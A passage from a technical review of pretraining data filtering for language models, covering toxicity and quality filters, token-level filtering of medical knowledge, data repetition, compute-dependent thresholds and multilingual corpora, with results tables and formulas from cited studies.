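|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, mild (threshold 0.9) | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity, medium (0.7) | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Toxicity, strict (0.3) | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| C4's word list | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | – |
| Least toxic text removed | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Quality, mild (0.975) | 91% | +7.3 | −0.1 | +2.5 |
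| Quality, strict (0.7) | 46% | +9.6 | +1.8 | +0.7 |

Toxicity filters made models less toxic but worse at the other two tasks, while quality filters improved question answering but increased toxic output. The amount of text removed can't explain this difference, since the strict quality filter removed more than any toxicity filter, and the model trained on the remaining text still answered questions slightly better than the one trained on unfiltered text.

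In the table, the medium toxicity filter, which uses a classifier, reduced toxic output almost as much as C4's word list and removed less of the text (14 per cent instead of 21).

It is less clear why a quality filter should make a model more toxic. The strong language in books might be the reason, but removing the *highest*-quality text also raised toxic output, by 9.7 per cent. A single scale from bad to good text doesn't explain both results.

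Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, because the team trained only one model on most versions of the text. The paper gives two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, and they differ by up to 1.9 points on individual recognition tests. The large falls in toxic output are more reliable, although the team used Perspective API both to choose which text to remove and to help assess the output.

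A model used to moderate a forum needs to recognise toxic text. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers preserve this ability in pretraining and deal with toxic output afterwards.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further, or adjust it in other ways, to make it polite and helpful before release. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic pretraining text makes these adjustments work better. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up as much as 25 per cent of the total.

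One of the corrections was steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. Researchers first find a direction in that activity, a list of numbers $v_{\text{tox}}$, that distinguishes toxic text from other text. At each step they push the activity the opposite way. The difficulty is that a model has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept $i$ with its nearest neighbour:

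$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

All directions have length 1. If the directions for toxicity and informal speech have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model 1 unit against toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the direction for informal speech. With an overlap of 0.3, it moves only 0.3 units. In a tiny artificial model, the overlap for a rare pattern fell as the researchers added more examples of it. They expected the same for toxicity, which is rare in a filtered corpus such as C4.

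The table shows how toxic the models' continuations were on prompts from a dataset called ToxiGen, from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text:

| Correction | C4 only: toxicity | Loss | 10% from 4chan: toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt that asks for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Further training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
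| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Before correction, the model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model, but any of the corrections made it less toxic. Weak steering gave the best trade-off, cutting toxicity by two thirds while barely changing the loss. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxic output but raised perplexity from about 14 to 25. Steering worked best when about 10 per cent of the training text came from 4chan, and toxicity rose again at higher proportions.

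The result supports testing a toxicity filter on the finished model instead of the raw one, but it is weaker evidence for ending filtering. The models were small, the team trained each version only twice, and C4 and 4chan are extremes that leave out most of the web. The benefit also disappears if someone removes the correction, which is easy to do with a model that anyone can download. Under strong steering, deliberate attacks succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time against the 4chan model and 46 per cent against the C4 model, but with 200 prompts that difference could be chance.

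### Withholding dangerous knowledge

Some developers also filter text to keep a model from learning how to do something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon. This knowledge often appears in accurate, well-written text, so an effective quality filter will tend to keep it.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied this kind of filter with medicine as a harmless stand-in, because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. They wanted a model that knew as little medicine as possible but still knew biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, drugs and virology as medicine, but not public health, psychology or childcare. They used FineWeb-Edu, whose educational filter favours medical knowledge, because models trained on ordinary FineWeb had done poorly on medical questions in early tests.

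They compared three ways of removing it:

- **Document filtering** drops every document that a classifier labels as medical.
- **Token masking** leaves medical words in place, but the model doesn't learn to predict them.
- **Token removal** also replaces those words with a marker, so the model never reads them.

For the two token methods, the training loss becomes

$$L = -\sum_i m_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

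where $m_i$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. From a local news report about a driver's heart attack, the model would still learn about the bus, the road and the delay.

The largest models tested had 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as a model trained with medical tokens removed. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which is closely related to medicine, and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities.

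On open-ended questions, the token-filtered models were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained with token masking still answered despite having lost the relevant knowledge, and listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

A developer would therefore want the model to refuse such questions. Token removal helped with this, although the work on toxicity suggests that refusal should be harder to teach to a model that has seen little of the subject. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily distinguish words it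 has learned from words it hasn't, whereas toxicity mostly consists of familiar words in a hostile context. The filtered models were indeed poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another.

Token removal also made the lost knowledge harder to restore. When the researchers tried to restore it by training their largest models on medical papers, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text to recover as a model that had learned medicine and then had it suppressed by a standard "unlearning" method.

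Filtering whole documents also removes harmless text. The document classifier labelled 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Token filtering avoids most of this loss but needs a label for every token. To get these labels, the researchers used the internal features of an existing model to mark medical words in a sample of documents, then trained a classifier with 224 million parameters to do the same for the whole corpus. Running this classifier takes a small fraction of the computation used for pretraining. A stricter threshold removes more medical text but also makes the model worse at everything else.

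Filtering has to start early, because leaving the first 40 per cent of training unfiltered made it about ten times less effective. The experiments don't show what happens in far larger models, which might learn a subject from the few passages that a classifier misses. A filter also can't stop a user from pasting the missing knowledge into a prompt, so Rathi and Radford recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. For knowledge with both good and bad uses, they suggest that a developer could release the filtered model to the public and train a version for trusted users on the removed text.

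## How much text to discard

A stricter filter leaves better text but less of it. To build DCLM's corpus, Li and colleagues kept about 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in their pool, or 1.6 per cent. A common rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computation is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens. Four passes through DCLM's corpus would supply only 15.2 trillion. Many developers also train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

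A looser filter would leave enough text to train on without repeating any. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that DCLM's version of RefinedWeb, which has passed only the surface rules, contains 24 trillion tokens. The developer can therefore choose between repeating a small amount of good text and training once on a large amount of ordinary text.

### The value of a second reading

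Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on subsets of C4 to measure what repetition costs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. Further passes added less and less. The team expressed this as an effective number of tokens, $D'$:

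$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, and $R^{*}$ is a constant that the team estimated at about 15. The formula makes a second reading worth 97 per cent of fresh text and a sixteenth reading worth 38 per cent. For DCLM's corpus it gives these values:

| Passes | Tokens read (trillions) | Worth in fresh tokens (trillions) |
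|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 15.2 | 14.1 |
| 6 | 22.8 | 20.0 |
| 16 | 60.8 | 39.8 |

Six passes would therefore be enough for the trillion-parameter model under the 20-token rule. Repetition can't make the corpus worth more than 16 times its distinct text, or about 61 trillion tokens. In practice the limit may come sooner. Some models trained for 44 passes over their text got worse partway through training, which the formula can't represent. The formula was also derived from models less than a hundredth the size of the one in this example.

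Muennighoff and colleagues also tested whether filtering is still worthwhile when text is scarce. Benchmark results improved when they kept only the quarter of C4 with the lowest perplexity under a Wikipedia model and trained on it for almost two passes. Results did not improve when they removed passages that overlapped with other documents and trained on the remainder for four passes. Filtering helped more on a noisier corpus, so they recommend using it only on noisy text. They also found that they could replace up to half of the training text with Python code without lowering scores on language tasks.

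Developers often repeat only the text they value most, as Olmo 3 does. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated text from one subject or source up to seven times and filled the rest of the training budget with web pages read once. Loss on unseen mathematical text was lowest at about five passes, while Wikipedia, code and medical text did best with fewer. The amount of distinct text hardly affected the best number of passes. Larger models could use slightly more repetition if the total training text grew with them, but less if the total stayed fixed.

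Repeating a small part of a corpus many times can harm a model. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating 0.1 per cent of the training text 100 times made a model significantly worse. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) studies the same problem in models with up to 344 million parameters. It cautions that developers could use such findings to justify stricter filters, which might remove useful text in smaller languages just because it looks repetitive.

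### When a stricter filter selects worse text

A strict filter can also lower a model's accuracy when plenty of text is left. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Leo Gao used a classifier like GPT-3's and the same random cut-off, and varied the parameter $\alpha$ so that the filter discarded between 41 and 93 per cent of documents. Gao kept every training set at 40 gigabytes by running the stricter filters over more of Common Crawl, and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each set. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell, and on almost every task the strictest filter did not give the best result. GPT-3's filter was stricter than any of these, discarding about 98.7 per cent.

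Gao suspects Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people use it as a target. A strict filter would keep pages that superficially resemble the reference text, whether or not they are good. In a simple version of this idea, a page's score is

$$s = q + e$$

where $q$ is its quality and $e$ is incidental resemblance, such as a similar length. If $q$ and $e$ are independent and follow the same normal distribution around zero, the average quality of pages with score $s$ is $s/2$. High-scoring pages are then only half as good as they look, but they are still better than pages with lower scores. This version predicts that a stricter filter will bring smaller and smaller gains. It doesn't predict a fall, so something else must have got worse.

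Gao's next experiment suggests that the filtered text lacked variety. He trained another classifier to tell books from OpenWebText, a corpus similar to the filter's reference text, and applied it to the filtered sets. As the filter became stricter, the share of book-like pages stayed level until about 60 per cent of documents had been discarded, then dropped sharply. It should have risen if the filter favoured good writing in general. The share of pages resembling medical abstracts fell even earlier.

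This test shows that the filter favored OpenWebText's style over that of books, but it doesn't show that the discarded pages were good. The fall in accuracy may also be specific to this classifier, since strict filters mostly raised accuracy in Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments. Gao did not expect his thresholds to carry over to other classifiers, tasks or corpora.

### Thresholds that depend on the budget

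Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that a good threshold depends on how much computation the training will use. They trained models to match images with captions, starting with 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that keeps about 10 per cent of them. After processing 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered set scored 7.5 points higher on average across 18 tasks than the one trained on the unfiltered set. After about 450 million, the second model overtook the first. By then, the first model had seen each of its pairs about 35 times, compared with only three or four times for the second.

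They model the fading value of a repeated example with a half-life $\tau$. After $k$ repeats, its utility is

$$b_{k+1} = b \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

where $b$ is its utility on first reading. Suppose that $\tau$ is 10 and a good pair starts with twice the utility of an ordinary one. After ten repeats, the good pair is worth no more than an ordinary pair that the model has never seen. The turning point for language models could be quite different, because these image models learn by comparing pairs with each other, and doubling the number of pairs quadruples the number of possible comparisons.

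The benchmark-targeted method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* showed a similar pattern in language models, even though no model read a page twice. The researchers ranked the text in Nemotron-CC and trained models on the top 3, 10, 30 or 100 per cent. The strictest filter was best for small budgets, and looser ones overtook it as budgets grew. They fitted this formula for the percentage to keep:

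$$F = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

$C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The formula gives 4 per cent at $10^{20}$ operations, 13 per cent at $10^{22}$ and 100 per cent at about $4 \times 10^{25}$. Training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes more operations than that, $1.2 \times 10^{26}$.

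That last figure is unreliable because the models behind the fit used at most $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and the researchers note that a different curve might fit better as the share approaches 100 per cent. Nemotron-CC is also far cleaner than raw Common Crawl, and language models rewrote nearly a third of it, so keeping all of it is very different from using no filter.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports a similar test with classifiers based on reference text. An appendix is headed "Optimal thresholds vary with compute", but it reports no clear trend after allowing for noise. Nait Saada and colleagues think the other team's reliance on extrapolation probably explains the disagreement.

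The results may conflict less than they appear to. The models listed in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* used about $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $9 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Over that range, the formula predicts that the best share rises only from 2 to 7 per cent, a change that noisy benchmark scores could easily hide. Most of the dispute is therefore about compute budgets that neither team tested.

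Model size seems to matter more than the length of training. In the paper that introduced the formula, the best threshold loosened much more slowly when models of a fixed size were trained on more tokens.

### Training on everything

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the loosest possible threshold. They looked for the lowest loss that each body of text could produce, whatever the cost in computation:

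$$\mathcal{L}^{*}(D) = \min_{M,N} \ell\left(\mathcal{A}(D, M, N)\right)$$

$\mathcal{A}(D, M, N)$ is a model with $M$ parameters trained on text $D$ for $N$ steps, and $\ell$ is its loss. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that simpler methods that make better use of computation eventually outperform those built on human judgement.

Nobody could search for this minimum on the whole of Common Crawl, so the team drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM's pool. They made five filtered versions of it:

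| Filter | Share left | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Gopher's limits on repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All of RefinedWeb's rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM's full pipeline | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, with separate runs for different lengths of training. With little compute, the unfiltered pool gave the worst results. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five filtered versions. The lowest loss on the unfiltered pool was 3.37, reached by the largest model, and loss was still falling as models grew. The smallest model still did worse on the unfiltered pool than on four of the filtered versions after 100 billion tokens, or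 about 150 passes over the pool.

The team measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, which was written by a language model. The models trained on raw pages became better at predicting this text than those trained on filtered text, even though all three corpora are much cleaner than Common Crawl. Results on three benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

A shortage of text doesn't seem to fully explain why the filtered versions did worse. A model with a billion parameters can memorize nearly all of 14 million tokens, but the unfiltered pool still gave better results when the team gave the DCLM version 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The looser filters also did worse than no filtering, although they left far more text. The experiment doesn't identify which of the discarded pages helped, and they may have included many good pages that the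 filters rejected by mistake.

#### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues tested how much bad text a model can tolerate by adding some to the pool. They added strings of invented words, drawn from a list of 10,000 random letter combinations, and extra web pages with their words shuffled.

Random strings and shuffled pages both made the smallest model worse. For larger models, the harm from random strings nearly disappeared, and shuffled pages became useful. Models with 330 million parameters did better with shuffled pages than without them after about 11 billion tokens of training, even when shuffled pages outnumbered real ones several times over. The exception was the version with eight times as much shuffled text as real text, which had not caught up after 100 billion tokens but was still improving.

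A shuffled page still shows which words occur together. A model that reads "Paris the is France capital of" can learn that Paris has something to do with France. But the shuffled text did some harm at the beginning of documents, where a model can't yet tell whether the words will be in order.

The team illustrates the role of size with a much simpler linear model. It has room for $r$ independent patterns, while the data contain $\rho$ patterns with strengths $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ Its lowest possible error is

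$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

If the data contain more patterns than the model has room for, patterns from junk compete with useful ones, and the weakest are lost. Once $r$ is at least $\rho$, the sum is zero and the junk does no harm. The result describes the best possible model, so it leaves out the computation spent training a real model on junk.

### How far away the crossing is

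Larger pools need much more training before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text outperformed text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion tokens, and ten passes through 10 billion tokens. Making the pool 15 times larger thus increased the training needed about 150-fold. Larger models needed fewer passes.

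Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to DCLM's whole pool in two ways, fixing either the number of tokens per parameter at 600 or the number of passes at four. Both methods put the crossing near $10^{30}$ operations. Citing an August 2025 document on xAI's Grok 4, the researchers put the largest training runs near $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The crossing is about 2,000 times higher, although the largest runs have probably grown since. They also cite a forecast of runs of $10^{29}$ operations by 2030, which is still only a tenth of the crossing.

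Both estimates call for about $10^{30}$ operations, but they imply models of very different sizes. With four passes over 240 trillion tokens, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters. With 600 tokens per parameter, it would have about 17 trillion parameters and would read the whole pool about 42 times. The largest pool in the experiments was also 24,000 times smaller than the real one, so the projection is a rough guide at best. It covers only RefinedWeb's rules, and a better filter could move the crossing further away or prevent it.

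A random sample of the web also contains far fewer copies of the same page than the full crawl. Unfiltered text is useful mainly because it offers more to learn, but at full scale much of the extra text would be repetition. Mohri and colleagues don't expect the repetition to change their general conclusion.

#### False text that looks good

Junk is harmless partly because a large model can recognise it. A false statement in a well-written page gives no such signal, and the researchers expect a model that often reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn the wrong capital. They work out when a filter would help. Let $p$ be the share of relevant training text that supports the right answer, $t$ the share of this correct text that the filter keeps, and $f$ the share of incorrect text that it keeps. The loss on the right answer falls by

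$$-\log\left(p + (1-p)\frac{f}{t}\right)$$

If 90 per cent of the relevant text is correct, a filter that keeps 10 per cent of the correct text and 5 per cent of the incorrect text raises the correct share to 95 per cent. If it keeps 10 per cent of both, the share stays at 90 per cent. If it keeps 10 per cent of the correct text and 20 per cent of the incorrect text, the share falls to 82 per cent. A filter that responds only to style could have any of these effects, depending on who writes in that style. Gururangan and colleagues' copy of GPT-3's filter scored reliable and unreliable news about the same, which is close to the case where the share stays the same.

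To estimate how common false text is, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini judge them. Pages that supported the right answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1 in astronomy, biology, genetics and world religions. The researchers picked subjects with rare keywords, which made the pages easier to find, but such subjects may attract less misinformation than vaccines or elections do.

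The pool also ends before 2023, so it contains little text written by AI. The researchers expect the share of such text on the web to grow and don't know whether it will do harm. They haven't tested whether models trained on the whole pool write more abusive text or learn more dangerous facts, either of which would be a separate reason to filter.

### Repeating good text with present budgets

For budgets well below the crossing, good evidence supports filtering strictly and repeating the text that remains. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM's corpus with the version of RefinedWeb of which it is the top 10 per cent. With the same total number of training tokens, ten passes over DCLM's corpus gave better results than one pass over that version of RefinedWeb.

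This worked only after they increased the weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and makes it harder to memorize text. The table shows how models with 12.6 billion parameters scored on DCLM's 22 tasks after training on 252 billion tokens:

| Passes over the text | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
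| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the performance lost by training for ten passes. Ten passes over DCLM's whole corpus would supply 38 trillion tokens, nearly twice what the trillion-parameter model needs. But the model would train on many pages more than ten times, because 83 per cent of one large version of the corpus was copies and near copies.

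Fang and Mohri reached different conclusions because Fang's experiments were limited by computation and Mohri's by the amount of text. Fang's models trained on RefinedWeb only once, whereas Mohri's could train on every version of the text as many times as helped. Fang and colleagues expect that if text became much scarcer than computation, training on RefinedWeb a few times would beat training on DCLM's corpus very many times.

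A developer can repeat some pages more than others. Fang and colleagues simulated a shortage of distinct text and trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. A model trained about three times on each selected document scored 40.4. A model trained more often on documents the classifier rated higher, up to five times, scored 41.2. The gain is small and may be due to chance. With plenty of distinct text, training once on the best documents worked as well as training on some of them up to four times.

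## Quality filters in languages other than English

About 40 per cent of the documents that FineWeb's developers extracted from Common Crawl passed their check for English. *FineWeb2* describes how they filtered the other 60 per cent. They tried the cut-offs FineWeb used for English on nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. The cut-offs were unusable for two of the three groups of rules, because a single rule would have removed either over 75 per cent of the text in at least one language or nothing.

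### Rules that assume English

Many surface rules count words, and the simplest way is to split the text at spaces, but Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words. The Chinese sentence 我坐公共汽车去上班 ("I take the bus to work") has five words, but a program that splits at spaces finds one, so a long page could fail Gopher's minimum of 50 words. Splitting the sentence correctly gives an average word length of 1.8 characters, so a page of similar text would fail Gopher's minimum average of 3. German has the opposite problem because its long compound words raise the average.

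C4's rules for filtering English text can reject ordinary sentences in other languages. C4 keeps a line only if it ends in one of a few English punctuation marks, but the Chinese full stop is a different character, Hindi traditionally ends a sentence with a vertical bar, and Thai rarely uses full stops. C4 also requires at least three words per line, but some languages can express the same sentence in fewer words than English. "I missed the bus" is only two words in Turkish, "Otobüsü kaçırdım".

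FineWeb2 collected word-splitting programs for as many languages as possible. For languages without one, it used the program for a related language, such as the Italian program for Sicilian.

### Text in the wrong language

A more basic problem is that a corpus may not be in the language on its label. In the best-known audit of this problem, *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers read samples of up to 100 lines from 205 corpora in five collections. Two of the collections, OSCAR and mC4 (the multilingual version of C4), hold ordinary text in one language at a time. The other three pair sentences with their translations.

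Fifteen of the 205 samples had no usable sentences, and 87 had fewer than half. Most of the bad samples came from the translation collections, where a wrong translation also counted as an error. In OSCAR and mC4, fewer than half the sentences were usable in 20 of 99 samples. The standard was low, since any real text in the right language passed, even a single word or a menu item.

| | OSCAR | mC4 |
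|---|---|---|
| Languages audited | 51 | 48 |
| Usable sentences, each language counted equally | 87% | 72% |
| Usable sentences, weighted by size of corpus | 99% | 93% |

The weighted figures are higher because English and a few other large languages supply most of the sentences, and their text was nearly all usable. A developer who checked a random sample of the whole collection would have noticed little wrong, even though much of mC4's Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, was really Kinyarwanda, from Rwanda. The volunteers deliberately sampled many of the smallest languages, and the collections are now old, so these figures don't describe current corpora.

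Even an accurate language classifier can produce a corpus like this. *FineWeb2* gives the share of pages labelled as a language that are really in it:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{x \cdot \text{recall}}{x \cdot \text{recall} + (1 - x) \cdot \text{fpr}}$$

Here $x$ is the language's share of the web, recall is the share of its pages that the classifier finds, and fpr is the share of all other pages that it mislabels as this language. If one page in 100,000 is in the language, and the classifier finds 95 per cent of those pages and mislabels one in 1,000 of the others, then precision is 0.9 per cent, and over 99 per cent of the resulting corpus is in other languages.

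Native speakers checked 2,000 pages that the FineWeb2 pipeline had labelled as Gilaki, a relative of Persian spoken in northern Iran, and found that only 2.1 per cent were in Gilaki. A further filter kept only pages that had at least one word common in Gilaki and rare in other languages, or a web address that pointed to the language. This raised the share to 27 per cent and lost few of the real Gilaki pages. The same method raised the share of correctly labelled pages from 69 to 95 per cent for Bavarian, but only from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent for Moroccan Arabic.

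#### How a word rule let in two terabytes

Gopher's rule about common words should catch pages labelled with the wrong language, because an English page contains few of the most common words of another language. FineWeb2 compiled a list of these words for each language from that language's Wikipedia and required every page to contain at least two of them.

The word rule failed at first for Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers. The pipeline had labelled 2 terabytes of text as Dagbani, equal in size to a tenth of the finished corpus for all languages, and most of it was English and German. The rule removed very little of this text because its list of common Dagbani words contained many English ones. The list came from the Dagbani Wikipedia, and editors of small Wikipedias often copy English articles to translate later. After the team removed the English articles and made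 a new list, the same rule removed over 99 per cent of the text.

### Thresholds from a language's own statistics

The FineWeb2 team also set a separate threshold for each language classifier score. If $X$ is the set of scores for pages labelled as a given language, the threshold is

$$t = \max\{0.3, \min\{0.9, \text{median}(X) - \sigma(X)\}\}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Russian gets 0.9 because the classifier is usually confident about it. Swahili gets 0.3, which still removes 64 per cent of its pages. In a test, that threshold raised the average benchmark score of a Swahili model from 8.8 to 10.9. mC4 had used 0.7 for every language. The formula chose a threshold in the best range for seven of the nine test languages, though the team had designed it with results from those same languages.

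For the surface rules, they compared several ways to translate an English cut-off into another language, and trained 207 models on the results. They chose a different method for each group of rules:

| Rules | How the new cut-off is set | Average rank | Rank with no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line endings and line length (FineWeb) | removes 10% of the language's Wikipedia | 3.0 of 8 | 7.0 |
| Word length and share of alphabetic words (Gopher) | removes the same share of Wikipedia as the English cut-off does in English | 3.2 of 8 | 6.3 |
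| Repetition (Gopher) | lies as many standard deviations from the average as in English | 2.2 of 7 | 6.2 |

For repetition, the cut-off for language $\ell$ is

$$t_\ell = \mu_\ell + \frac{t_{\text{en}} - \mu_{\text{en}}}{\sigma_{\text{en}}}\, \sigma_\ell$$

where $\mu$ is the average across web pages. As an invented example, suppose that 5 per cent of the lines on an average English page are duplicates, with a standard deviation of 10. Gopher's limit of 30 per cent is then 2.5 standard deviations above the average. In a language with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 12, the limit becomes 38 per cent.

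These methods adjust for differences in grammar and spelling, but they can also adjust for differences in quality. If a language's web pages contain more spam, the limit on repetition rises and more spam passes the filter. Some rules stay fixed, including the 50-word minimum, although 50 words of Turkish usually convey more information than 50 words of English.

Models trained on FineWeb2 beat those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of the 14 languages tested. Five of the 14 were not used in designing FineWeb2. In some languages, models trained on a corpus that specialists had built by hand did better still. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, most of which have no benchmarks for testing whether its filtering thresholds work.

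### New classifiers for Arabic and German

Arabic is the sixth most spoken language in the world, but only about 0.6 per cent of Common Crawl's pages are in Arabic. AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, built an Arabic corpus with rules adapted from FineWeb. Applying the rules and removing duplicates together raised average accuracy only from 33.6 to 34.0 per cent.

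They then trained three fastText classifiers, which differed in their examples of good and poor text:

- **A:** Wikipedia against Common Crawl's own plain text, after filtering and removal of duplicates
- **B:** Wikipedia, news and an earlier Arabic web corpus against unfiltered plain text
- **C:** Wikipedia and the Arabic part of FineWeb2 against unfiltered pages from an extraction program

People labelled 100 documents as good or poor. Half were Common Crawl's plain text, and half came from Trafilatura, a more careful extraction program. The accuracy and F1 scores in the paper imply these counts:

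| Classifier | Plain text: good kept (of 3) | Poor kept (of 47) | Trafilatura: good kept (of 23) | Poor kept (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 22 | 22 | 3 |

A and B found none of the good documents in the plain text, but there were only three. A was 94 per cent accurate there because it rejected every document. Its result on the other half is more worrying because it missed 21 of 23 good documents. A classifier that has only Wikipedia as its model of good text may be unable to distinguish good Arabic web pages from bad ones.

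C probably worked because its good examples included filtered web pages, so a page no longer had to resemble an encyclopedia to be kept. But the test can't isolate the cause, because B's examples also included web text and C also had different examples of poor text. The extraction program may matter too, since C did well only on documents extracted with Trafilatura, which FineWeb2 also used. On plain text, C kept nearly half of the poor documents. Training on the documents C selected raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

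A classifier for educational value did slightly better, with a gain of 0.7 points. AlOtaibi and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 72B rate 100,000 Arabic pages using FineWeb-Edu's rubric. They kept the rubric in English because the model followed an Arabic translation less well and gave lower scores with it.

*From Data to Device* reports that the developers of the German model ELMOD also rebuilt the FineWeb-Edu method, using a Mistral model's ratings of 1.4 million German documents. In tests with 20 billion tokens, a minimum score of 1 didn't help, a minimum of 2 did, and a minimum of 3 gave no further gain. The Arabic team also used 2, whereas FineWeb-Edu uses 3. The method worked in both languages, but each team needed new ratings and a new cut-off.

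### One classifier for several languages

Many languages have too little good text to train their own classifier. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec et al., 2026) tested whether a classifier can learn quality in some languages and recognise it in others. The study used embeddings from XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on about 100 languages that gives similar numbers to passages with similar meanings, whatever their language. The good training examples were mostly questions and answers, instructions and encyclopedic text, and the poor ones were random pages from FineWeb2.

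The team filtered French text with several classifiers and trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 103 billion tokens of each selection:

| Languages the classifier learned from | Average accuracy on French tests (%) |
|---|---|
| No filter | 39.5 |
| Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan | 40.6 |
| French | 40.9 |
| Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic | 41.5 |

The Nordic classifier did best on French, although it was trained without any French examples. Turki and colleagues suggest that the classifier trained on French's close relatives learned grammatical patterns that don't quite fit French. A simpler possible explanation is that the Nordic classifier used a larger set of good examples than the other two. Its lead may also be chance, because changing only a classifier's random seed moved French results by 0.8 points, more than the 0.6 points separating the Nordic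 classifier from the French one.

A quality classifier can be useful in a language it wasn't trained on. Turki and colleagues point out that it may be responding to features that look alike in every language, such as Wikipedia's formatting or the layout of instructions, rather than recognising good writing.

They also trained one classifier on many languages at once. With the same share of text kept, it beat a single-language classifier by 0.5 points in Chinese, 1.0 in Spanish and 0.5 in Arabic, but was 0.2 behind in French. The abstract reports a gain of 1.2 points for French, but this compares the top 15 per cent of pages under the shared classifier with the top 10 per cent under the French one. The retention rate itself made a clear difference:

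| Share kept by the shared classifier | French | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.6 | 38.6 | 37.0 |
| 15% | 42.1 | 39.0 | – |
| 20% | – | – | 37.1 |
| 56% | – | – | 37.6 |

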